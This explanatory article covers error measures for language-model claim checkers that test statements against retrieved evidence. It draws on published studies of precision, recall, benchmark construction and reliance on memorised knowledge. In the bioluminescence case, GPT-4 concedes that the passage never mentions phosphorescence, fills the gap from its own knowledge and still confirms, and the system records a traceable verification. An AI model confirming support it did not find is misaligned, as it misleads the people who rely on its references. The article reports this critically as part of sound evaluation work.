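# Precision, recall and human review when language models check claims against retrieved evidence

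## Claims, evidence passages and the ways a verdict can be wrong

Automated claim checking uses software to decide whether evidence supports a factual statement. When a language model does the checking, a search system retrieves passages that may be relevant to the statement, and the model judges whether a passage supports it. Developers use such checkers to find errors in databases, to test whether a citation supports the sentence it follows, and to catch made-up claims in chatbot answers that draw on documents. They automate this work mostly because human checkers are expensive and can cover only a small fraction of the statements that need checking.

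How much human review an automated checker needs depends on the kinds of error it makes. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) reports a precision of 88% and a recall of 44%, and concludes that false confirmations still call for human oversight while the modest recall is acceptable. Evaluating that conclusion requires knowing what the two percentages count and what they leave out.

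### From claim to verdict

A claim is a single factual statement that someone can check, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile". Sentences in ordinary prose often contain several claims, so a checker has to split the text first, and it does not always separate the claims correctly. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a rule-based splitter to break 916 answers into 7,926 claims. One of these still contained two facts, the date of a woman's arrest and the 15-year sentence she could face, and the source text supported only the second.

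Databases often store claims in a form that needs no splitting. A triple is a claim written as subject, relation and object: *Santiago – capital of – Chile*. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), which specifies a standard web format for such data, calls the relation a "predicate" and defines asserting a triple as claiming that the relationship holds. Many triples together make a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent the relations between them. Santiago and Chile are two nodes, "capital of" is the edge that joins them, and other edges might link Chile to its neighbours.

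Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that serves Wikipedia and its sister projects, holds about 1.5 billion statements of this kind. The Library Carpentry glossary describes a Wikidata statement as a property and a value attached to an item, "optionally supported by references". Adam and Kliegr queried Wikidata and found 53 statements about the Czech president Václav Havel that lacked a reference even though Wikidata's own rules require one.

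Their system checks claims written as triples of subject, relation and object. It sends each triple to a web search engine, keeps the top five results and splits each page into paragraphs. It then asks a language model, one paragraph at a time, whether the triple follows from the paragraph. When the model accepts a paragraph, the system stores it as a reference and skips to the next page, so one claim can have several references. If the model accepts no paragraph on any page, the claim stays unconfirmed, which is a weaker verdict than refuted.

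Other designs differ in what the model sees and what it may answer. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave their model up to eight passages at once and let it choose between supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information. For counting errors, all such schemes reduce to whether the checker returns "supported", which is a confirmation, or anything else.

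Many of these checkers are zero-shot, meaning that a general language model works from instructions alone. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a zero-shot prompt describes the task without worked examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several; none of them changes the model itself. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. Adam and Kliegr call their method zero-shot, which fits their main test on biomedical triples, but in a second test on everyday sentences they include one example of each possible answer in the prompt.

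### Truth, support and retrieval

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the claim is true, whether a given passage supports it, and whether the search found the right passage.

Whether a claim is true and whether a passage supports it are separate questions. A passage about Santiago's metro does not support the claim that Santiago is the capital of Chile, though the claim is true. A guidebook that wrongly names Valparaíso as the capital does support the false claim that Valparaíso is the capital, and a checker that marks this claim as supported is correct. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses "factuality" for whether a claim is true and "attribution" for whether the cited evidence entails it. A checker of the kind described here assesses only attribution, so its verdicts can be no more reliable than the sources it searches.

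Support is also stricter than relevance. An example in *SEVA* (2026) pairs the claim that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries with a source that reports 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The source is on topic and matches half the claim, but the correct verdict is that it does not support the claim. Language models that act as judges have trouble separating relevance from support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes a test in which models rated the two separately. On relevance, they disagreed most often about sources with the right topic but the wrong facts.

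A passage can fail to support a claim by contradicting it or by leaving it open. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, illustrate both with a news item about Apple shares reaching a record high. The claim that the shares fell sharply contradicts the item, while the claim that iPhone X sales in emerging markets drove the rise goes beyond it. They count both as hallucinations, the field's term for model output that its source does not support. But under a labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), the judge may not call an answer a hallucination only because it contains something absent from the reference. In what follows, a claim counts as unsupported whether the passage contradicts it or leaves it open.

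Retrieval needs its own measure because a single accuracy score for the whole system doesn't show whether the search missed a relevant passage or the model misjudged a passage it was given. *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of the field by Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), lists one such measure, the hit rate, which is how often a relevant document appears among the top search results.

Pavlíček and colleagues separated retrieval errors from judging errors by running the same 293 claims under easy and hard search conditions, with one 9-billion-parameter model as judge. In the easy condition, the store held little besides the evidence that human annotators had marked, and a single search returned all the marked evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of those 62 cases the model had been given the complete evidence.

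In some of these failures, the model read the evidence correctly but gave the wrong verdict. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, it found the sentence that refutes the claim and reasoned to the right conclusion, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic consistency rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Other apparent errors were disagreements between the model and the annotators about how much inference counts as proof. For example, the annotators held that a passage describing a film as science fiction refutes the claim that it is a horror film, and the model did not.

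In the hard condition, the system searched about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or a large archive of web pages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the loss came from claims that the evidence could not settle. Where supporting or refuting evidence existed, the model did about as well as it had with the smaller store, so missing passages were not the main cause. For the claims that could not be settled, the smaller store had often held nothing on the subject, but the full one held related pages, and the model drew firm verdicts from them.

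### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a search returns one passage for each of 100 claims. Careful readers find that the passage supports the claim in 20 cases and does not in the other 80. A checker then judges all 100 pairs without seeing the readers' answers.

| | Passage supports the claim | Passage does not support the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker confirms** | 12 correct confirmations (true positives, TP) | 4 false confirmations (false positives, FP) | 16 |
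| **Checker does not confirm** | 8 missed confirmations (false negatives, FN) | 76 correct rejections (true negatives, TN) | 84 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of confirmations that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 12/16 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of supported claims that the checker confirms | TP / (TP + FN) | 12/20 = 60% |
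| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 67% |
| False positive rate | Share of unsupported claims that the checker confirms | FP / (FP + TN) | 4/80 = 5% |
| False discovery rate | Share of confirmations that are wrong (1 − precision) | FP / (TP + FP) | 4/16 = 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and the share of unsupported claims that the checker rejects | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | (60% + 95%) / 2 = 77.5% |

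The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are calculated from the same four mistakes, but the first divides them by the 80 unsupported claims, giving 5%, and the second by the 16 confirmations, giving 25%. The false positive rate is useful for estimating how many unsupported claims will be wrongly confirmed, and the false discovery rate for estimating how many claims in a confirmed list to distrust.

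Some published work confuses these terms. Adam and Kliegr report that 12% of their checker's confirmations were wrong and call this a "false positive rate", but by the definitions above it is the false discovery rate. Their checker confirmed 107 of 1,719 unsupported claims, so its false positive rate was 6.2%.

A model can also wrongly confirm a sizable share of unsupported claims even when few of its confirmations are wrong. Bergeron and colleagues tested a small model trained to check claims on 16,311 claims, more than nine in ten of which had support. It wrongly confirmed 282 of the 1,266 unsupported claims, a false positive rate of 22%, but those 282 were only 2% of its 13,931 confirmations. Neither rate can be inferred from the other without the base rate, the share of supported claims among all those submitted.

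Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has a related weakness, because a checker can score well by always giving the most common verdict. The invented checker gets 88 of 100 verdicts right, but a checker that never confirmed anything would get 80. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the recall for each possible verdict, would be only 50% for the second checker. Pavlíček and colleagues tested their system on 100 real-world claims, 66 of them false according to the reference labels. Its accuracy was 65.0%, one point lower than if it had answered "refuted" every time. Its balanced accuracy over four possible verdicts was 57.6%, compared with 25% for always answering "refuted". Rahman and colleagues report that precision, recall and F1 are standard in the field and caution that such classification scores can mislead when one label dominates.

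### Which verdict counts as positive

In the tables above, "positive" means the verdict "supported". Many studies of hallucination detection use it for "unsupported" instead, because they aim to detect unsupported claims. The formulas stay the same, but every cell's label changes. A false positive is then a supported claim that the detector wrongly flags, and a false negative is an unsupported claim that it misses.

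Relabelled in that way, the invented checker's precision rises from 75% to 90% (76/84), its recall from 60% to 95% (76/80) and its F1 from 67% to 93%, although its behaviour has not changed. Balanced accuracy stays at 77.5% because it averages recall over both kinds of claim, so it is the safest figure for comparing studies that use different conventions.

The choice of positive class changes published results just as much. Bergeron and colleagues treat "hallucinated" as positive, and on their counts the model's precision is 41% and its recall 78%. With "supported" as positive, the same counts give 98% and 91%. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) also treats "hallucinated" as positive. So does an appendix to *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of invented computer code, which restates its judges' acceptance and rejection rates as precision and recall. One judge's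 recall of 0.716 there means that it accepted 28% of the hallucinations, but a reader used to the other convention would think it had missed 28% of the good material.

From here on, "supported" is the positive verdict. A false positive, or false confirmation, occurs when the checker returns "supported" but the passage does not support the claim. A false negative, or missed confirmation, occurs when the passage supports the claim but the checker does not report it. Results from hallucination studies need converting before they can be compared with others. For instance, their "recall" is one minus the false positive rate under these definitions.

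### Stricter and looser rules

Most checkers can be adjusted to confirm claims more or less readily. A stricter checker confirms only the claims whose support looks clearest. Wrong confirmations tend to be among the doubtful cases, so a larger share of the remaining confirmations are correct. But recall falls, because the checker also misses supported claims whose passages make the point indirectly.

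Mulakkayala and colleagues published counts that show this. Their checker computes a support score for each claim by dividing the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A claim passes if its score reaches a set minimum. They compared the results with human annotations on 6,921 claims, all from answers that another detector had already flagged as suspect. Their figures, converted so that "supported" is the positive class, are as follows.

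| Minimum score to confirm | Precision | Recall | False confirmations | Missed confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 81% | 254 | 1,098 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 73% | 171 | 1,549 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 61% | 108 | 2,217 |

Precision hardly changed, because most of these claims had support and false confirmations were scarce at every setting, but the false positive rate fell from 21% to 9%. Going from the loosest rule to the strictest removed 146 false confirmations but added 1,119 missed confirmations, nearly eight for each false confirmation removed.

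## How a zero-shot checker reaches a verdict, and its measured error rates

A checker that produces no numerical score can still be strict or loose, because the answers offered in its prompt set the cut-off. Adam and Kliegr's checker is strict because its model chooses between three answers and the system treats only the most definite one as a confirmation.

### From a triple to a verdict

One unreferenced Wikidata statement about Václav Havel was *Václav Havel – award received – Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize*. To check it, the system joined the three parts into a Google query that excluded results containing Wikipedia. Of the top five hits, three were web pages about other winners of the prize and two were annual reports from Havel's foundation. The reports were PDF files, which the software cannot process, so the system kept only the three web pages.

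The system ignores any paragraph shorter than 100 characters. Adam and Kliegr judge paragraphs separately because an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT had found that irrelevant text around the key passage can lower accuracy, in some cases by as much as 48%. Each paragraph goes into a prompt together with the triple and the question "Can the given RDF be inferred from the given snippet?" (RDF is the web format for triples). The model has to pick one of three answers:

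- (a) the paragraph contains direct proof of the triple;
- (b) the paragraph contains some indications that the triple is true;
- (c) the triple definitely cannot be inferred from the paragraph.

A short program extracts the chosen letter from the reply. About 99% of replies also include the model's reasoning, which the system stores with the paragraph so that a person can later see what the verdict was based on.

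Leaving a page after the first paragraph that confirms the triple (a) saves computation, but the model never reads later paragraphs that might contradict it. Adam and Kliegr accept this risk because they believe few sources contradict themselves. They also expect a rule that no paragraph may dispute the triple to miss many more supported claims, because one over-cautious verdict could disqualify a whole document.

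The model found support for the Havel triple on two of the three pages, in about 15 seconds. One was a LinkedIn post in which IBM celebrated winning the prize for its Watson technology. The relevant paragraph mentions an award "given to the likes of Václav Havel", and its next sentence says that the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute has decided to honour a technology. The paragraph never names the prize. The model answered (a) because an award from this institute matched the triple. Adam and Kliegr checked both confirmations by hand and found them correct. But "direct proof" can include a small inference, as it did here. An institute may give more than one award, so a stricter reader could have chosen (b).

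The system does not filter web pages by quality. For another of Havel's awards, the Concordia Prize, the supporting passage was a list of honours on a website that publishes astrological birth charts. Adam and Kliegr acknowledge that web search returns sources of varying credibility, and they offer a second method that starts from the subject's Wikipedia article. The model looks for support in chunks of up to 10,000 characters and narrows a match down to one paragraph. The system then follows that paragraph's citations and runs the same prompt on the original sources. This method uses references that Wikipedia's editors have vetted, but it reaches fewer documents and takes longer. Checking five statements about bioluminescence, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge, took more than 24 minutes.

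### What happens to the middle answer

Answer (b) is for paragraphs that suggest that the triple is true but don't prove it. Adam and Kliegr count both (b) and (c) as "no" to favour precision over recall.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the choice has this effect. Suppose the model answers (a) for *A* triples, of which a share *p* really have support, and (b) for *B* triples, of which a share *q* have support. If both answers counted as confirmations, precision would be

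(*A* × *p* + *B* × *q*) / (*A* + *B*).

This is a weighted average of *p* and *q*, so precision falls whenever *q* is smaller than *p*. That is likely, since the prompt reserves (a) for the clearest evidence. Recall cannot fall, because counting more answers as confirmations never removes a supported triple already found.

The paper gives no figures for this looser rule, so the size of the trade-off for this checker is unknown. Anyone could work it out by recounting the model's published raw responses.

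A study with a similar three-level verdict gives some idea of what a recount might show. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how human judges and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence from a computer-written answer. For 6,742 sentences, the human judges didn't see the model's rating. The published counts can be used to calculate GPT-4o's error rates under a strict and a loose rule, counting a sentence as supported only if the human rating was "full support".

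| GPT-4o ratings counted as a confirmation | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support only | 66% | 74% | 27% |
| Full or partial support | 48% | 96% | 72% |

The loose rule finds nearly every supported sentence, but more than half of its confirmations are wrong. The human judges found full support for only a quarter of the sentences that GPT-4o rated as partly supported.

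These rates do not carry over directly to the triple checker. "Partial support" means the passage supports only part of a sentence, while "some indications" can mean weak evidence for the whole triple. The human ratings are also open to dispute. Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge re-examine 537 cases where GPT-4o and the first human judge had disagreed. When the first judge had worked unaided, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first judge 31% of the time. GPT-4o's true precision was therefore probably higher than the table shows.

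Disagreement over middle verdicts is common. *GANDR* (2026) describes a checker for legal citations that labels assertions as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Two annotators labelled 148 assertions without seeing its verdicts. When the checker marked an assertion as having a problem, the annotators agreed with it 80% of the time, but its exact verdict matched theirs in only 46% of cases. Merging several answers into a yes or no, as the triple checker does, therefore discards distinctions that models often get wrong anyway.

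### The BioRED-Verify test

To measure error rates, Adam and Kliegr needed triples with known correct verdicts. They adapted a collection described in *BioRED* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2022) of 600 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Experts had marked the relations between genes, diseases, chemicals and other entities in these abstracts. Three annotators worked on each abstract, and a senior annotator reviewed the cases they could not agree on.

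BioRED has eight types of relation, and the new test uses two of them, positive correlation and negative correlation. Adam and Kliegr chose these because they exclude each other, whereas the broader type "association" could overlap with both. The labels are more technical than the language of the abstracts. Luo and colleagues classify treatment as a negative correlation, for example, so an abstract reporting that a drug treats a disease supports the triple *drug – negative correlation – disease*, even if the word "correlation" doesn't appear in it.

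This selection produced 1,719 triples, each with the abstract that supports it. BioRED contains no false triples, so Adam and Kliegr made 1,719 of them by replacing the object with a different entity of the same type, such as one disease with another. They threw out any replacement that recreated a triple already in the data. They call the full set of 3,438 triples BioRED-Verify.

The judge was Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024 and anyone can download. Its standing instructions included the sentence "Work only with the text given to you." The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was 0.1, low enough that repeated runs give nearly the same answers. Each triple came with its abstract, so the test involved no web search and measured only how well the model judged a passage it already had.

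Adam and Kliegr report the two relations in separate tables. Adding them together gives the totals.

| Relation | Correct confirmations | False confirmations | Missed confirmations | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive correlation | 589 | 92 | 430 | 927 |
| Negative correlation | 175 | 15 | 525 | 685 |
| **Total** | **764** | **107** | **955** | **1,612** |

The checker confirmed 871 triples and was right about 764 of them, a precision of 87.7%. There were 1,719 supported triples, so its recall was 44.4%. Recall varied widely between relations and entity types. The 107 false confirmations give a false discovery rate of 12%, which the paper mislabels, and a false positive rate of 6.2%.

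The precision figure also depends on the share of triples that had support, which was exactly half in this test. With the same error rates, a larger share of the checker's confirmations would be wrong in a collection where fewer than half of the triples had support.

Balanced accuracy is a better guide here than F1, which combines precision and recall. The checker has a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 50% for a program that confirmed every triple without reading anything. The checker's F1 is only 59.0%, while that program's would be 67%, because its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%.

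Adam and Kliegr point out that their checker's F1 is almost identical to the 58.9% that Luo and colleagues obtained with PubMedBERT, a model trained on biomedical text. The match is not evidence that the two systems are equally good, because the scores come from different tasks. PubMedBERT had to find the related pairs in each abstract and choose among eight types of relation, while the checker only had to accept or reject a triple it was given. Adam and Kliegr also note that the earlier test covered more relations and contained none of their false triples.

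### Causes of the errors

According to Adam and Kliegr, almost all of the false confirmations occurred because the model accepted a triple when the abstract supported only part of it. They attribute this to the model's failure to interpret the triple format as expressing a single statement.

The format may be only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o made a similar mistake with ordinary sentences. Thakur and colleagues found that it sometimes overlooked information at the end of a sentence and rated the sentence as fully supported. The object likewise comes last in a triple. BioRED-Verify also makes partial matches the most likely kind of error, because each of its false triples changes only the object. Other kinds of false triple might have revealed other weaknesses.

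Missed confirmations were about nine times as common as false ones, and they had more varied causes. In many cases, the model failed to find a relation that the abstract contained. In several others, it found the relation but rejected the triple because the abstract named the subject in slightly different words. Adam and Kliegr saw the same kind of error in their second test, which used everyday sentences. Llama 3 70B was given a description of a woman sitting in a chair and the statement that a girl is sitting. It called the statement a contradiction because a woman and a girl are not the same, though the annotators had accepted it.

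Differences in naming matter more in biomedicine than in everyday text, because one gene or chemical can have several names. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by linking every mention of an entity to an identifier in a standard database. The checker had no list of equivalent names, so it had to recognise each variant from the abstract or its training.

The strict reading of answer (b) also added to the misses. For some of the 955 missed triples, the model may have noticed evidence but described it as "some indications". The scoring rule would have caused those misses, and a looser rule would recover them. Adam and Kliegr attribute the low recall partly to their preference for precision and partly to the specialised subject matter, but they do not estimate how much each contributed.

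Some of the reference labels may be debatable too. Luo and colleagues found 78% agreement between their annotators on relations, compared with 97% on entities. The annotators settled their differences before the data was released, but a model could reasonably give either answer on a relation that divided experts. Some of the false triples may also be mislabelled. If the annotators overlooked a relation, a random replacement could produce a triple that the abstract supports, and the test would score a correct confirmation as an error.

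### Comparison with a trained model

Adam and Kliegr also ran BioRED-Verify through nli-deberta-base, a much smaller model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For each pair of sentences, it returns entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Because it works best on single sentences, they split every abstract into sentences, compared each one with the triple, and combined the results in two ways:

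- Under the loose rule, the abstract supports the triple if at least one sentence entails it.
- Under the strict rule, at least one sentence must entail the triple and no sentence may contradict it.

The table adds up their counts for both relations.

| Checker | Correct confirmations | False confirmations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, zero-shot | 764 | 107 | 88% | 44% | 59% |
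| nli-deberta-base, loose rule | 104 | 12 | 90% | 6% | 11% |
| nli-deberta-base, strict rule | 12 | 0 | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The smaller model's confirmations were at least as reliable as Llama's, but it made too few to be of much practical use. The strict rule confirmed no negative correlations.

The test put this model at a disadvantage. Relations in BioRED can span several sentences. Luo and colleagues give the example of a gene variant and the inherited disease it causes, which appear in different sentences of the same abstract. This model reads one sentence at a time, so it cannot connect them. The strict rule also blocks a confirmation if the model mistakenly labels any one sentence a "contradiction", and the average abstract has about 12 sentences. In addition, the model was trained on general text rather than biomedical papers.

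Untuned entailment models can struggle with medical text even when a single passage holds the answer. *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell correct medical answers from copies with one small factual change, such as a different drug or number. It scored the detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and altered answers. Given the right passage, an off-the-shelf entailment model scored 57%, while a strong general language model scored 91%.

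Training on suitable material can reverse the ranking. *VerifAI* (2026) reports that a DeBERTa model, from the same family as the one above, outperformed GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o at checking biomedical claims after further training on such claims. The GPT-4 models worked zero-shot. Adam and Kliegr's results show that a large zero-shot model beats a small, poorly matched one, but not how it would compare with a specialised checker. They did not test MiniCheck, which was trained specifically to compare claims with documents and which they describe as the closest work to their own.

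### How realistic the false triples are

How much the 6.2% false positive rate tells us depends on how hard the false triples are to reject. A standard way to create them is to replace an entity at random, but this can produce claims that are too easy to reject. *KBGAN* (2017) gives the example of *New Orleans – located in – Louisiana*. Replacing Louisiana with a random entity might give *New Orleans – located in – Barack Obama*, which a system can reject from the entity type alone, since a person is not a place. Rejecting *New Orleans – located in – Florida* requires some knowledge of geography. BioRED-Verify avoids type mismatches because the new object always has the same type as the old one.

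Even so, an object of the right type can be easy to reject. *CoDEx* (2020) compared random replacements with plausible falsehoods, such as the triple stating that Frédéric Chopin was a conductor. The plausible falsehoods used objects of the correct type that prediction models had ranked among their top ten guesses, and the resulting triples were confirmed by hand to be false. Five models were 97% to 99% accurate at telling true triples from randomly altered ones, but 80% to 84% accurate when the false triples were plausible. These models learn patterns from a knowledge graph and read no passages, so the size of the drop may not apply to a checker that works from text.

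A checker that reads an abstract can more easily reject a triple with a substituted object if the abstract never mentions that object. For example, an abstract might report that the drug captopril lowered patients' blood pressure but gave some of them a cough, which supports the triple *captopril – negative correlation – hypertension*. The checker can reject a version that replaces hypertension with psoriasis simply because psoriasis isn't in the abstract. If cough replaces hypertension, both terms are there, so the checker has to work out that the drug caused the cough instead of relieving it.

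Adam and Kliegr do not say that replacements had to come from the same abstract. BioRED contains 778 distinct diseases, so one picked at random from the whole collection would seldom appear in a given abstract. If they drew replacements this way, most of the false triples named a disease missing from the abstract, as in the psoriasis example, and the false positive rate on harder cases could be well above 6.2%.

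BioRED-Verify also has no false triples that join the right entities with the wrong relation, such as *captopril – positive correlation – hypertension*. These errors may be harder to spot. Kwok and colleagues made small changes to medical answers and found that reversed negations, such as "with head injuries" changed to "without head injuries", were the hardest to detect. Replaced entities and terms, which made up 54% of their changes, were easier to detect.

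Knowledge graphs also contain errors that random replacement does not imitate. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated values, wrong mappings between databases, and overly broad relations. Its own test still uses replacements of the same type, as BioRED-Verify does, because standard collections contain only true triples.

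The abstracts also made the task easier because every supported triple came with one that experts had already found to support it, while a live system has to work with whatever its search returns. In the tests by Kwok and colleagues, the strong language model that scored 91% with the right passage scored about 35% with a wrong one, lower than with no passage at all.

Claims that people or models have actually written are a more realistic test, and results on them vary widely so far. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes an audit of 300 claims from text by language models. Where annotators reached a consensus, they upheld 97% of the "supported" verdicts from VeriScore, which checks claims against web evidence, but only 76% of the "supported" verdicts based on Wikipedia. The corresponding false discovery rates are 3% and 24%, compared with 12% for BioRED-Verify. The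 audit deliberately balanced the verdicts in its sample, so neither figure is an estimate for all claims, but the gap shows that precision can depend heavily on the checker and its evidence.

Llama 3 70B is now an old model. Even in 2024, when Adam and Kliegr compared it with a larger Llama model on everyday sentences, the larger model made fewer errors. The 88% and 44% therefore describe one 2024 model, tested with one strict prompt and one artificial set of false claims.

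## Whether the model judges from the passage or from memory

BioRED-Verify cannot show whether Llama 3 based its verdicts on the abstracts or on its memory of facts from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. Most of the supported triples in the test are also true in the world, and most of the altered ones are probably false, so a model that ignored the abstracts and answered from memory could still score well. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can resolve many claims from memory alone.

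Answering from memory defeats the purpose of a checker that supplies references, though it may do little harm if the user only wants to know whether a claim is true. If a model has learned that Santiago is the capital of Chile and returns "supported" for a page about the city's metro, this false confirmation adds a reference to the database that doesn't contain the fact. A reviewer who checks only whether the claim is true will not notice the error. A model can also miss a confirmation by rejecting a well-supported claim because it conflicts with what the model learned.

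### The bioluminescence case

One of Adam and Kliegr's examples is a false confirmation of this kind. They used GPT-4 to check the triple *bioluminescence – different from – phosphorescence*, where bioluminescence is the light that living things produce. The system followed a Wikipedia citation to a 2001 *Bay Journal* article about night lights around Chesapeake Bay. According to GPT-4's reply, the relevant paragraph explains how a substance called luciferin and the enzyme luciferase produce light without heat, and contrasts this with burning fuel.

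In the same reply, GPT-4 wrote that phosphorescence is "not directly mentioned or described in the snippet". It then added its own definition, the delayed re-emission of absorbed light, and concluded that the difference was "implicitly understood". The system's automatic report recorded a match in the primary source, and the paper presents the result as a verification traceable to a specific passage. The paper's caption also names the wrong triple, referring to biofluorescence although the reply is about phosphorescence.

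A "different from" triple nearly always needs some inference, because few texts state that two things differ. A passage that described both kinds of light might reasonably count as support. This passage described only bioluminescence, and the model supplied the other half of the comparison. Under the three-answer prompt, the right answer was "some indications" at best, which the system counts as a no.

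Adam and Kliegr designed their prompts to suppress stored knowledge, but they call it an intuition that prompting can do this and say that more research is needed to confirm it. Their evidence is the triple about Havel's Concordia Prize, which Llama 3 70B wrongly rejected without a passage and accepted when given the list of his honours. This shows that a passage can supply a fact the model lacks, but not that the model will withhold confirmation when it knows the fact and the passage doesn't mention it.

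### Taking the evidence away

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave a model a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and asked for a verdict (support, refute or not enough information) and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, over four rounds of deletion. A model that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

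One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the supporting sentence was removed, a small Llama model gave the same verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead.

The table gives results for FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns show accuracy after deletion as a share of the model's initial accuracy, so a lower figure means the verdicts depended more on the evidence.

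| Model | Initial accuracy | Share kept after first deletion | Share kept after fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |

The figures after the first deletion probably overstate the role of memory. The models had cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence, so some of the marked evidence stayed in the text. Annotators may also have left other useful sentences unmarked, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. A model that kept its verdict could therefore have been relying on evidence still in the text. The later rounds are a better guide, and the models differ widely in them. Gemini and Qwen dropped nearly all their verdicts, while Llama kept about a third.

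On SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, the four models kept 24% to 52% of their accuracy after the first deletion but at most 7% after the fourth. Models may remember less about specialised findings than about famous bands, or a short abstract may have no plausible sentences left. Either way, the problem matters for the triple checker, because most of the web page paragraphs it reads contain no evidence for the triple.

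Deng and colleagues also looked inside a model for signs that it was relying on memory. They recorded which neurons (the network's small computing units) were most active when the model checked claims against evidence, and which were most active when it had only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, and each included neurons the other lacked. Deng and colleagues take this as support for the idea that stored knowledge interferes with judging from evidence. The support is weak because two versions of the same task would share many neurons anyway, and the overlap can't show what produced a particular verdict.

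A second, more informative measurement showed that as the prompt contained less evidence, the model's internal state moved towards the state it had when answering from memory. Some movement is expected, because a prompt with less evidence resembles a prompt with none. But the internal state of a model trained to depend on evidence moved less on three of the four collections.

### Training a checker to depend on its evidence

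That model came from a training method that Deng and colleagues call REAL. Each training claim appears twice. With the full text, the model learns to return the right verdict and its supporting sentences. With those sentences removed, it learns to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. Human annotators had missed some evidence, so three other language models searched for more, and the method removed any additional sentence that a majority of them picked.

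| Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER | Initial accuracy | Share kept after first deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 83% | 56% |
| Ordinary training on claims with evidence | 96% | 89% |
| REAL | 96% | 1% |

Ordinary training raised accuracy as much as REAL but made the verdicts much less dependent on the evidence, a difference that a developer would miss by looking only at accuracy. The effect of REAL carried over to three collections that it had not trained on, where the model kept 4% to 8% of its accuracy after the first deletion. Its initial accuracy was slightly lower than after ordinary training on two of these collections, but on climate claims it was 75%, compared with 84%.

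The experiments leave out claims that had no relevant evidence to begin with, so they do not measure the false positive rate on the passages a search engine typically returns. REAL also requires thousands of labelled examples, so it lacks the main convenience of a zero-shot checker.

### When the passage contradicts memory

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a text contradicts what a model has learned. They asked 13 models to grade answers to quiz questions against a reference answer, and in some cases replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. The models still had to grade by the reference, much as a checker should judge by the passage.

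GPT-4o's accuracy at judging answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answer was replaced with a random wrong one. The models erred mainly by rejecting answers that matched the altered reference, the equivalent of a missed confirmation. Accuracy barely fell when the altered reference matched a model's own belief, which is good evidence that memory caused the drop. Worked examples, more detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step did not solve the problem, which is a reason to doubt that an instruction such as "Work only with the text given to you" is enough on its own. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets.

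Whether a checker should defer to the passage depends on its purpose. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to reach the truth, so they counted resisting a false passage as a success. They first asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and treated a belief as confident if the verdict never changed. Depending on the model, accurate evidence then corrected only 25% to 44% of the confident wrong beliefs, while misleading evidence overturned 28% to 70% of the confident correct ones.

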